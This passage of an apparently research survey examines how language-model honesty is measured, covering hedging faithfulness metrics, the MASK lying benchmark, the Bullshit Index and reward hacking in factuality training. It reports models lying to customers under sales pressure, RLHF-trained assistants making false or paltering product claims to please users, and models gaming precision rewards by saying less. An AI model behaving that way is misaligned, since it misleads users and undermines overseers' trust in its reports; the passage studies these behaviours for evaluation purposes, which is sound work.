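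Decisiveness is how sure the answer sounds, defined as the probability a reader would assign to A from the wording alone. In practice, a language model estimates this probability. A flat statement scores close to 1, and "it may have been" scores around 0.5.

The faithfulness of the answer is 1 minus the average gap between the two:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness(A) − confidence(A)| over all claims

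For the biography, suppose the model's confidence is 1 for each known fact and 0.5 for each guess.

| How the model writes the biography | Average gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| States all ten claims flatly | (6 × 0 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Hedges only the four guesses, at 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Says "about 80 percent sure" of all ten | (6 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.3) ÷ 10 = 0.24 | 0.76 |

This measure distinguishes the bluffing model from the candid one, unlike precision with the hedges stripped. But the bluffing model still gets 0.80, because its confidence is high for most of its claims. A model that always sounded certain could score high if the questions were easy.

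Researchers therefore usually report an adjusted score called cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation). They group the answers by confidence, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, average the faithfulness within each group, and then weight the groups equally. Yona and colleagues say that the best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and that a model would score 0.5 if its decisiveness were unrelated to its confidence.

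The second statement holds for a model that always sounds certain. But a model that described every claim as a fifty-fifty guess would score about 0.75 under the formula if every level of confidence occurred, because its average gap would be 0.25. A model can therefore have a cMFG of 0.7 even if its hedges carry no information. To interpret the score, a reader also needs to know whether the model's hedges varied.

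### Hedging in long answers

Most studies of hedging use short questions, but atomic-fact metrics are designed for long answers, where a model could express doubt about one claim and not the next. In *UNCLE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this. They point out that open prompts make models hard to compare fairly, because one model may express doubt about a film's plot and another about its awards, or a model may hedge only minor details. Each of their roughly 4,000 questions therefore lists what the answer must cover. One asks for an introduction to *The Godfather* that includes its director, producer, cast, release date, running time, language and awards. The questions cover people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases, and the correct answers come from the database Wikidata.

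For each item, Yang and colleagues first asked the model a short question five times. They classed the fact as known to the model if at least one of the five answers was right, and as unknown otherwise. They then asked for the long answer, telling the model to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of, and used GPT-4o to label each item correct, incorrect or uncertain.

Despite the instruction, the ten models expressed uncertainty about only 0.8 to 6.0 percent of the facts they didn't know and presented almost all the rest as if they were sure. The table shows four of the models. The first column is not in the paper but follows from its other figures.

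| Percent | Facts unknown to the model | Unknown facts that it hedged | Hedges that fell on unknown facts | Known facts stated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15 | 6.0 | 13.8 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 23 | 0.8 | 40.0 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38 | 1.1 | 41.2 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 51 | 4.0 | 57.8 | 79.9 |

GPT-4 hedged unknown facts more often than any other model, but its hedges seem to have been placed no better than at random. About 15 percent of the facts were unknown to it, and 13.8 percent of its hedges were on those facts. Llama 3 70B rarely hedged, but its hedges were on unknown facts almost twice as often as random hedges would have been.

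These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better. The definition of "known" is also generous. If a model gets a film's running time right once in five attempts, the fact counts as known and a hedge counts as a mistake, even though the model has good reason to hedge by the measure of faithfulness. A model that gives the same wrong running time all five times fails if it states that time without hedging, though it may be sincerely reporting what it believes. *UNCLE* therefore measures whether models hedge where they lack the right answer, not whether they hedge where they are unsure.

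Training changed the models' behaviour more than prompting did. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on long answers with and without suitable hedges, and the share of unknown facts that it hedged rose from 1.1 to 40.7 percent. But it also hedged many facts that it had previously got right, and the share of known facts that it stated correctly fell from 81.6 to 57.6 percent. Overall, the share of facts that it handled properly, by stating what it knew and hedging what it did not, barely changed, from 50.7 to 51.1 percent. Mistral 7B gained more when the training mixed long and short answers, rising from 46.9 to 53.7 percent.

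### Teaching models to match their own confidence

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models on hedges derived from the models' own consistency. Their method, faithful uncertainty tuning, needs no information about which answers are correct. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model each question ten times.
2. For each answer, calculate the confidence from how many of the other answers contradict it.
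3. Look up a matching hedge in a table based on studies of how people interpret such words. Confidence from 0.55 to 0.70 becomes "likely", for example, and anything above 0.90 becomes "certain".
4. Add the hedge to the answer, and train the model on the results.

The researchers used three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and 5,654 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Without training, the models' cMFG was 0.52 or 0.53, and a prompt that asked for hedges raised it only to between 0.55 and 0.59. Training with hedges worked into the sentence raised it to between 0.71 and 0.79. The largest model did almost as well on two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points.

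A model could score about 0.75 by hedging every claim equally, so the score alone would not prove that the training worked. Better evidence is that the largest model used the whole range of hedges, from "impossible" to "certain", and that its score held up with a different set of hedging phrases.

Some of the resulting answers are strange, though. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." It called its answer "impossible" or "almost impossible" on more than half of the test questions. If a model gives a different name each time it is asked, it has no settled view, but it has not ruled anyone out. "I don't know, but it might be Bryan Elsley" would describe its uncertainty more accurately.

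An extractor that strips hedges would also misread such sentences. It would turn the reply into "Bryan Elsley directed *Two of Us*", which is nearly the opposite of its original meaning. The paper's own accuracy test has a similar flaw, because it counts an answer as correct if it contains the right name, even in a sentence that describes that name as impossible.

The training covered only short answers. For long texts, Neil Band and colleagues developed a method called linguistic calibration in 2024. As Eikema and colleagues describe it, the method first summarises how far several sampled answers agree, then trains the model further so that the hedges in a long text, such as "I am 70% sure", reflect how often the claims turn out to be correct. Faithful uncertainty tuning instead trains hedges to match the model's own confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. Readers would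 benefit more from hedges that reflect accuracy, but only hedges that match the model's confidence are evidence of honesty.

### Whose meaning of "probably"

Decisiveness relies on how people understand a hedge. A model might use "perhaps" in its own way and still be informative if it did so consistently, just as colleagues learn that a cautious person's "not impossible" means yes. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each model and question set, they averaged the model's confidence over all sentences containing a given hedge, and they treated the absence of a hedge as a marker too.

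The averages for different hedges were close together. Their standard deviation was only 8 to 29 percent of their mean, depending on the model, so "likely" and "I think" often went with similar levels of confidence. A hedge's meaning also changed with the subject. When Liu and Cohan used GPT-5's averages from one set of questions to predict its confidence in new sentences with the same hedges, the typical error was 0.11 on questions from the same set and 0.26 on those from other sets.

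Most models ranked their markers in a fairly consistent order across subjects, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3 32B, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.88 when sentences without a hedge counted as a marker and 0.27 when they did not. A hedge from this model therefore indicates some doubt, but the choice of hedge indicates little about how much doubt.

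One reservation is that the strongest models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, may give almost the same answer every time to most questions. Their average confidence would then be high for every hedge, so there would be little difference between hedges to measure. Liu and Cohan reply that confidence usually ranged from 0 to 1 within a set of questions, but a few very low values could produce that range.

There is also evidence that hedges can be informative. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-5 mini to hedge when unsure and converted its wording into a confidence score from 0 to 100. On SimpleQA's difficult questions, these scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81, and the percentages the model gave when asked directly for its confidence did equally well. On the easier NQ-Open questions, the AUROC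 was 0.74 for the percentages but only 0.60 for the hedges. Refusals counted as zero confidence, so some of the separation came from answers like "I don't know".

Readers also interpret hedges differently. One person may take "probably" to mean 60 percent and another 90. Tao and colleagues collected five ratings for each of 10,000 hedged sentences but kept only 1,622 sentences in their final test set, because they required at least three ratings within a narrow range. This is only a rough measure of how much readers disagree, because some raters were careless. A few gave a rating of 100 to sentences that declined to answer.

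They also tested the prompt that other researchers had used to estimate decisiveness. With GPT-5 as the judge, its estimates typically differed from the average human rating by about 17 points out of 100, while those of a small model trained on human ratings were off by about 7. The 17-point error is large compared with the differences in faithfulness between many models, so small gaps in cMFG probably mean little.

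These problems justify caution about fine distinctions between hedges, but not ignoring hedges altogether. Readers may disagree about whether "probably" means 60 or 90 percent, but few would take it to mean the same as a flat assertion. A metric that sorted claims only as hedged or unhedged could still distinguish the biography that hedges its doubtful claims from the one that states them as fact. Where precision matters, a model can give a numerical probability instead of a verbal hedge.

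Another objection is that people prefer decisive answers and find constant hedging tiresome. Yona and colleagues reply that a long answer can limit hedging to specific details, such as a particular date or line of code. In the biography of Marta Brandt, that would mean hedging four of the ten claims, or including a single sentence saying that the details of her early life are uncertain.

### Consistent and wrong

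A model's hedges can match its confidence perfectly even when its claims are wrong. The model that always gives 1972 instead of 1974 as the year Brandt began its services has a confidence of 1, so stating the date without a hedge is fully faithful. Eikema and colleagues and Yona and colleagues both accept this limit, and the latter call such errors "honest mistakes". The label fits because the wording reflects the model's confidence. But the reader gets no warning of the error, so measuring faithfulness cannot replace checking claims against a reference source. Such errors may be common, since Simhi and colleagues found that models often made mistakes with high certainty even when they had the relevant knowledge.

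Faithfulness compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, which is a harder problem for anyone using it to test honesty. If a model promoting Brandt Ferries says the company has never lost a ship, and repeats this in all ten further answers, its confidence counts as 1 and the unhedged claim is perfectly faithful. The measure would detect the lie only if the evaluator also asked about the company's record in a neutral prompt.

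## Statements compared with the model's own beliefs

Premise 6 is that a model's statements match its beliefs. An evaluator can test this by comparing the model's answers to neutral questions with what it says when it has a reason to deceive.

### True or false, believed or disbelieved

A claim can be true or false, and the speaker can believe or disbelieve it.

| | The speaker believes the claim | The speaker disbelieves the claim |
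|---|---|---|
| **True** | Sincere and correct: Brandt has four ships | True by accident: Ibbieta's comrade is in the cemetery |
| **False** | Sincere mistake: Brandt began its services in 1972 | Ordinary lie: Brandt has never lost a ship |

An atomic-fact score depends only on whether each claim is true. Suppose two models each make 100 claims about Brandt, and five of each model's claims are false. Both models score 95 percent, even if one believes all five of its false claims and the other disbelieves all five.

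High precision limits outright lying. If a model is nearly always right about a subject, almost every claim it disbelieves will be false, so at a score of 95 percent only about five claims in a hundred could be lies. But this limit applies only to the answers that researchers scored, and the usual prompts give a model little reason to lie. A developer who wants to know what the model will tell customers as a salesperson needs to test it with prompts that ask it to sell something.

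### How MASK detects a lie

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) is a test of this kind, published in March 2025 by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the page for the benchmark's leaderboard, describes the procedure. Applied to the ferry company, it would work as follows:

1. **Proposition.** The researchers choose a statement whose truth they know, such as "Brandt has lost a ship".
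2. **Pressure prompt.** They give the model a reason to deny it. For example, they tell the model to win customers for Brandt, and a customer then asks whether any of its ships has ever sunk. The reply is the statement, S.
3. **Belief questions.** In separate conversations without this pressure, they ask the model directly whether Brandt has lost a ship, three times. If the three answers agree, they ask two related questions, such as how many ships Brandt has lost. If those answers fit too, the shared answer is the model's belief, B. Otherwise the model has no clear belief.
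4. **Extraction.** A second language model works out what S and B each imply about the proposition.
5. **Comparison.** If S and B differ, the model has lied. If they match, it was honest. If S is evasive or there is no clear B, the case goes into a third category.

MASK measures accuracy separately by comparing the model's belief, B, with the truth. A model that wrongly believes Brandt has never lost a ship, and tells the customer so, is inaccurate but honest.

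Some prompts pressure the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, invent statistics or write disinformation. Others test whether it will defend a false statement it has already made. In about a quarter of the cases, the prompt gives the model private information and encourages it to tell the user something else. MASK skips the belief questions in these cases and assumes that the model believes the private information.

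The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so evasive answers raise it. MASK also does not penalise omissions. If a customer asks whether a Brandt ship has ever sunk, and the model replies that all four ships passed their latest inspection, it has not contradicted its belief. The judge would probably class the reply as evasive, which would raise the score. MASK therefore tests honesty only in the narrow sense of not contradicting one's beliefs, and a model that misleads people with true statements can pass.

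### Accurate models that lied

Ren and colleagues found that ten leading models of early 2025 lied in 26.6 to 63.0 percent of cases. The table shows the models with the lowest and highest rates, with GPT-4o and a very small model for comparison. The third and last columns are calculations from the published figures.

| Percent | Honest | Lied | Evasive or no clear belief | Honesty score | Accuracy | Honest share of honest answers and lies |
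|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 | 82.2 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 55.5 | 78.6 | 33 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 72.5 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 23.0 | 51 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o have similar accuracy, but GPT-4o lied far more often. Both models usually had the right answer available, so a test of their knowledge would have revealed little of this difference. These results are the most direct evidence against relying on premise 6 without testing it.

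Running each prompt only once also missed some lies. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied at least once, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lying rate rose from 26.6 to 42.1 percent.

Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but appeared to lie more. Across all the models tested, training compute had a correlation of 87.3 percent with accuracy and −59.9 percent with the honesty score, where 100 percent would be a perfect positive correlation.

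The second correlation is hard to interpret because of models like Llama 3.2 1B. It has the highest honesty score in the table, although it was honest in only 13.9 percent of cases. It rarely lied because it rarely had a clear belief to contradict. A commenter on the researchers' LessWrong summary suggested leaving evasive answers and missing beliefs out of the score. The last column does this, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then comes out ahead.

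Ren and colleagues made a similar correction by excluding cases without a clear belief but keeping evasive answers. The negative correlation weakened, and it disappeared when they ran each prompt ten times. Their data therefore support the claim that models did not become more honest as they became more accurate, but offer much less support for the claim that models became less honest.

### Scores since the first tests

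Many later models have done much better. The highest honesty score on the leaderboard, which uses 500 cases that the researchers keep private, is now 96.3 percent. Scale AI's *MASK*, the September 2025 version of this leaderboard, already listed Claude Sonnet 4 at 95.3 percent when it reasoned before answering. But an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 scored 55.9 percent, and Mistral Medium 3 scored 42.6 percent. Models from the same year thus differed by more than 50 points, which suggests that developers' training choices affect honesty more than general progress in the technology does.

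A model that scores 95 percent would have openly told the truth as it saw it in perhaps 60 to 70 percent of cases, since Scale Labs puts the share of evasive answers and missing beliefs at roughly 25 to 35 percent across models. Some of the improvement may come from how the researchers collected the pressure prompts. The people who wrote them were trying to make seven particular models from 2024 lie, so the prompts may work less well on others.

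*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an independent replication, reports tests of seven newer models. Most fit the original pattern, in which models trained with more computing power scored lower on honesty. Two were much more honest than that pattern predicts and also among the most accurate, so knowledge and honesty can improve together.

The replication also found that a widely available program for running MASK had applied a stricter test of belief than the original paper did. The program's maintainers have since corrected it. A stricter test finds fewer beliefs, and cases without a belief can't count as lies, so the error could have made models look more honest.

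Developers have begun to use MASK in decisions about training and release. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines deception as "knowingly making false statements intended to be received as true", measures it with MASK, and reports that training the model to be honest reduced it. xAI had earlier set a 50 percent limit on its models' lying rate on MASK. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on LessWrong, xAI announced a week later that it had released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9 percent. xAI explained that people would use the model for programming, not as a general assistant.

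More recent model cards from the company, now called SpaceXAI, have sections on a test named "MASK-Rectified". These include the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, the latter for a model released in August 2026. The test's name suggests that it is a corrected version of MASK. If so, its results would not be comparable with the leaderboard's.

### The Bullshit Index

MASK sets aside cases in which a model has no clear belief. But a model also misrepresents what it knows when it tells a customer that a product has a feature without being sure that it does. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this behaviour in *Machine Bullshit*, drawing on Frankfurt's idea of speech that disregards the truth. They asked how closely a model's claims follow its beliefs.

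Their Bullshit Index uses two numbers for each statement. The belief p is the probability that the model gives to the statement being true, taken from its answer to a multiple-choice question. The claim y is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user that it is false. Then:

- r = (average p where y is 1 − average p where y is 0) ÷ σ × √(q(1 − q))
- Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

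Here σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, q is the share of claims for which y is 1, and r is the correlation between beliefs and claims.

Suppose passengers ask whether each of Brandt's four ships has a doctor on board, and the model's beliefs are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows the index for four sets of replies, with the replies in each set in the same order as the beliefs.

| Replies to passengers | r | Bullshit Index |
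|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes, no, no, yes | 0 | 1 |
| Yes, yes, yes, no | 0.65 | 0.35 |

A sincere model and a consistent liar both have an index near 0, because the liar's claims also depend on its beliefs. The sign of r distinguishes them. The index reaches 1 when the model's replies are unrelated to its beliefs. In the last row, the model gives one false assurance, about a ship that it thinks probably has no doctor.

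If the model said "yes" for all four ships, the formula would give no result, because there would be no "no" replies to compare. The index therefore cannot score a salesperson who promises everything to everyone, even though that is a clear example of indifference to truth.

### A shopping assistant trained to please

Liang and colleagues used the index in an online shopping test called Marketplace. A customer sees the prices of three products and asks which has a particular feature, such as an OLED screen on a television. The assistant also has a table of each product's features, and the table may be incomplete.

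The researchers took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios, the one the customer would most like to hear good news about, and made three versions of each scenario, 3,600 in all. The assistant's table lists the product as having the feature in one version, as lacking it in another, and doesn't specify in the third. Another language model then classified what the assistant had told the customer.

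The experiment compared two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Its ratings measured how satisfied the user was right after the conversation. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the assistant's table says about the feature | Before training | After training |
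|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In cases where the table gave no answer, the model's rate of "I don't know" responses fell from 62.3 percent before training to 9.7 percent afterwards. Llama 2 7B changed in much the same way.

Liang and colleagues asked the trained models separately what they believed, to check whether their false claims were sincere mistakes caused by confusion about the products. They conclude that the models had mainly stopped reporting the truth, rather than lost track of it. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95 percent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355), and the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80 percent.

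An atomic-fact metric with access to the feature table would catch many of these false claims. But only the assistant had that information, and a web search would find nothing about an invented television.

The experiment measures beliefs imperfectly because its belief question offers only "yes" and "no", even when the table doesn't specify the feature, so a model with no belief either way still has to choose one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of the chosen answer may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. The sharp rise in false claims does not depend on this measure, because the researchers knew what information each assistant had.

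### Paltering by language models

The same study looked for four kinds of misleading language: paltering, empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims. In Marketplace, all four became more common after RLHF. Paltering increased the most, by 57.8 percent, followed by unverified claims at 55.6 percent.

In one example, a customer wants the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before the training, Llama 3 8B correctly recommended a $302 machine that had one. Afterwards it recommended a $268 machine, saying it "may meet your requirement", although its table didn't specify that machine's filter. It correctly added that the $268 machine was corded and bagless, and mentioned the $302 one only as a more expensive alternative, without saying that it had the right filter. Most of the individual facts would pass a check, but the customer would probably buy the wrong product.

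Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of language harmed users by comparing it with how well their purchases turned out. Before RLHF, paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the value of the purchase on the study's scale. After RLHF, the drop was 0.89, larger than the 0.53 for unverified claims. These are only associations, but they suggest that selective truths can harm users more than unsupported statements do.

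To see whether this happens outside a shop, the researchers built BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of AI assistant, such as a financial adviser or an estate agent. RLHF increased paltering there too, but by a smaller 7.9 percent. In the models tested, telling a model to serve both the user and a company with its own interests made all four kinds of language more common, and asking it to reason before answering increased paltering and empty rhetoric.

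All these results depend on labels from a language model, o3-mini, and people often disagree about what those labels should be. Liang and colleagues showed 1,200 participants answers from 30 scenarios, with ten people judging each kind of language in each scenario. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words.

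For paltering, o3-mini's labels matched the majority's view in 70 percent of the scenarios. They matched in every case where at least 80 percent of the participants agreed, but those were the easiest cases. In a follow-up study, another 300 people read o3-mini's reasoning first, and 92 percent of their judgments about paltering agreed with its labels. The researchers concede that the reasoning probably influenced these people.

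Part of the disagreement arose because the participants saw only the conversation, so they had to recognise a misleading omission without knowing what the assistant had left out. Their low agreement is therefore less damaging to the study, but it also shows how hard it is for a customer to notice paltering. The comparison between a model before and after RLHF is more trustworthy than any absolute rate, provided o3-mini made the same kinds of mistakes on both versions.

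The Bullshit Index results for BullshitEval are less informative. GPT-4o mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o scored 0.987, close to the maximum of 1, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign of substantial indifference to truth. But this part of the test used only scenarios in which the prompt told the model about a drawback, such as a fund's high risk, and recorded whether the model disclosed it. If the model believed nearly all of these drawbacks were real, its beliefs hardly varied, leaving little for its disclosures to correlate with. A model that disclosed nine out of ten drawbacks could still have an index close to 1. The published correlations also seem to have a misplaced decimal point, since the −0.48 printed for GPT-4o mini would give an index of 0.52.

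### Knowledge that a model does not express

Both MASK and the Bullshit Index treat a model's answers to neutral questions as evidence of what it believes. But a model may hold information that doesn't appear even in those answers.

Zorik Gekhman and colleagues looked for such hidden knowledge in 2025. They collected right and wrong answers to factual questions and measured how often different methods ranked a right answer above a wrong one. Some methods used only what an outsider can observe, such as the probability the model gives each answer. Another used a probe trained to recognise right answers from the model's internal activity.

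In three open models, the probe beat the outside methods by a relative average of 40 percent. For some questions it ranked every right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts. Calderon and colleagues later studied much larger models, using only their written answers, and found a similar gap between storing a fact and recalling it.

A model that cannot produce the right answer in 1,000 attempts has no way to report it, even if it holds the information. This is a failure of recall, and like other such failures, it is weak evidence about the model's honesty. Counting all the information a model holds as belief stretches the idea of belief. It would mean that these models often say things they disbelieve, and that premise 6 fails even when nobody is pressing them to deceive.

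Honesty is hard to measure partly because a claim may count as believed when the evaluator asks the model a neutral question but as disbelieved when the evaluator uses a probe. The probe isn't always the better measure of what the model believes. It is trained on answers that people have labelled as right or wrong, so it may pick up a signal that the model never uses when generating an answer.

Researchers can test whether internal signals matter by changing them. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) compared models' internal activity after honest and dishonest prompts. They then added the difference to the models' activity as they answered MASK's questions, most strongly in the middle layers. The share of honest answers from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 20.8 to 38.0 percent, and the method also improved on unsteered answers in the other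 models discussed in detail.

Like the steering that Simhi and colleagues tried, this intervention supplied no facts, so its effect fits MASK's assumption that the models were withholding something they could have said. But the effect was only partial, and steering a single layer instead made two of the seven models less honest.

(These percentages are not MASK's usual honesty score. Ren and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B an honesty score of 76.5 percent but found openly honest answers in only 18.8 percent of cases, which is close to the starting figure here. Two papers can therefore report very different "honesty" for the same model on the same test.)

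### Whether models have beliefs

A more basic objection is that a language model has no beliefs to contradict. The biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu deny that language models believe anything in a meaningful sense. They also call the models' output bullshit, but they base this on what the designers intended.

Ren and colleagues reply with evidence that models store structured information about the world. For instance, a model trained on moves from the board game Othello keeps track of the board internally. They also found that larger models passed MASK's consistency checks more often. Liang and colleagues take a more practical approach, using "effective belief" to mean how a model internally represents reality.

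The practical approach is enough for most purposes. We can establish, without settling whether a model has a mind, that it gives one answer to a neutral question and the opposite answer when it is promoting a product. That pattern is what customers need to know about. The word "belief" is useful if it helps predict what the model will say in new situations, and the consistency checks are a modest test of whether it does.

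In another test, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o answer pressure prompts, then removed the pressure and asked whether each answer had been honest. Its replies matched MASK's verdict in 83.6 percent of the cases that MASK had classed as honest or lies. This supports the verdicts, although a model that tends to agree with any question that implies suspicion would also confess often.

### Whether neutral answers reveal them

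Even if models have beliefs in this practical sense, a neutral question may not reveal them. MASK's belief questions come with a short instruction to be a helpful assistant, which is itself a role. If training has taught a model to deny the capsizing whenever anyone asks, its neutral answer will match its sales pitch, and MASK will classify the model as honest but mistaken. Consistency checks can expose a falsehood that conflicts with the model's other answers, but not one that the model maintains in every related answer. MASK is therefore best at detecting lies that a model tells only in some situations.

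This comparison can also classify a statement as a lie when a person might not. If a user asks for a false press release about Brandt and the model writes it, the user knows that the text is false. The model has therefore deceived nobody in the conversation, though the release may mislead others later. The same is true when the model writes false statements for a character in a story. MASK's designers tried to filter out fictional scenarios and direct orders to lie, but according to Scale Labs, 15 to 25 percent of the prompts in most categories still explicitly ask the model to take a position it disbelieves, as do about half of the disinformation prompts.

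A lying rate of 45 percent therefore includes both lies that mislead customers and false statements that the model ghostwrites on request. Because people wrote the prompts to provoke lies, the rate doesn't show how often a model lies to ordinary users. Obedience doesn't seem to explain all of the lies, since an added instruction to be honest should then have removed most of them. When Ren and colleagues added one to the prompts for two small Llama 2 models, the models' honesty scores rose by only 12.2 and 8.8 points.

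### The case for judging truth instead

Evans and colleagues foresaw many of these difficulties in 2021 and instead proposed holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness. Human rules about lying depend on what the speaker believed and intended, and both are hard to establish and open to dispute for an AI system. Under their proposal, a system would fail if it made a "negligent falsehood", a statement that it should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. An outside body could apply this standard by examining what the system said, without having to determine what it believed or intended.

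The proposal also avoids a problem with punishing only lies, which would give developers a reason to build systems that sincerely believe convenient falsehoods. If Brandt's assistant had learned only from the company's brochures, it might honestly tell every passenger that no ship had ever sunk. Catching that error would require a test of truth, because the assistant would pass a test of honesty.

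This is the best argument for using a measure like factual precision in place of a test of honesty, and it is a strong one for a regulator or a passenger. It supports checking what a model says against evidence, but not treating the result as a finding about the model's beliefs, which Evans and colleagues deliberately set aside. Their broad sense of truthfulness also rules out paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, so an atomic-fact score measures only part of what they want.

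Tests of belief can also work when nobody knows the truth. MASK needs the right answer to measure accuracy, but not to detect a lie. Suppose Brandt launches a new ship and no inspector has published a report on it, so no reference source can show whether it is safe. An evaluator can still check whether the model gives the company's engineers one assessment of the ship and passengers a different one.

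## What models learn when trained on factual precision

A model trained on an atomic-fact score may learn to raise the score in ways its developers did not want, a problem known as reward hacking. It could raise its factual precision by omitting doubtful claims, but also by saying very little, repeating itself or changing the subject.

### From a score to a training signal

The basic method has three steps:

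1. The model answers each training question several times, with enough randomness that the answers differ.
2. A program such as FActScore scores each answer.
3. A training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable.

An early example is *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), which used ten short biographies of each of 355 well-known people, with 296 people for training and 59 for testing. *FLAME* (2024) used 4,950 biographies, also ten per person. Ten biographies form 45 pairs. In each pair, the biography with the higher FActScore became the preferred answer, and the researchers discarded ties.

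Both studies then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model to minimise a loss for each pair. If y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺) ÷ π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) ÷ π₀(y⁻))])

Here π is the probability the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability the starting model assigned to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

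A preference pair records only which of two answers scored higher. Suppose one biography of Marta Brandt has 9 of 10 claims supported and another has 24 of 30. The first has higher precision, 90 percent against 80, although the second contains 15 more supported facts. If many pairs are like this, the model learns to write less.

### Early results and FactAlign

The first methods worked best on the task they trained models for. In *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024), nearly all the preference algorithms raised Llama 3 8B's FActScore on biographies, but nearly all did poorly on other kinds of questions, including some with false premises. A model may also learn to exploit the program that scores it. *Mask-DPO* (2025) therefore took its training labels from one evaluator, ANAH-v2, and added FActScore as a second evaluator for testing.

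*FactAlign* trains on F1@100, which rewards completeness as well as precision, because precision alone is easy to exploit. It labels a whole answer as good if its F1@100 is above 0.75, and a sentence as good only if the evidence supports every claim in it. The model trains on these labels and then writes new answers to be labelled, for three rounds in all.

| | Precision before | Precision after | Claims per answer before | Claims per answer after |
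|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 77.4% | 79.6% | 66.8 | 135.1 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 74.4% | 78.3% | 81.5 | 106.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.9% | 78.5% | 121.5 | 132.6 |

Gemma mostly learned to write more. Its averages imply that supported claims rose from about 52 to 108 per answer, but unsupported ones also rose, from about 15 to 28. Llama 3 already wrote long answers, and its unsupported claims fell from about 34 to 29. (Despite the formula printed in the paper, the reported scores seem to count only supported claims towards recall.)

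The training behind these gains also included general preference data. Without the factuality data, one round of training still raised Gemma's F1@100 from 61.7 to 68.9 percent, but lowered its precision to 69.9 percent. Without the general data, the model often repeated itself and its precision fell to 65.7 percent, so the repetition doesn't look like a successful way of gaming the metric.

### Online reinforcement learning

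In the methods above, the program scores a batch of answers before training begins or between rounds. Online reinforcement learning scores new answers continuously as the model changes. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to long answers, using a faster version of VeriScore that takes under five seconds per answer instead of about two minutes.

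They started with Llama 3.1 8B and trained it to reason before answering. For each of 3,000 questions, they generated ten answers and trained the model to imitate the most precise one. They then used another 4,000 questions for reinforcement learning. The model wrote four answers to each question, and the algorithm favoured those with above-average rewards. If F of an answer's T claims are supported:

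reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise, so the third term rewards relevance and general quality. The weights λ and μ determine how much the second and third terms count.

The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

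| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Imitation of the most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Online, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Online, precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
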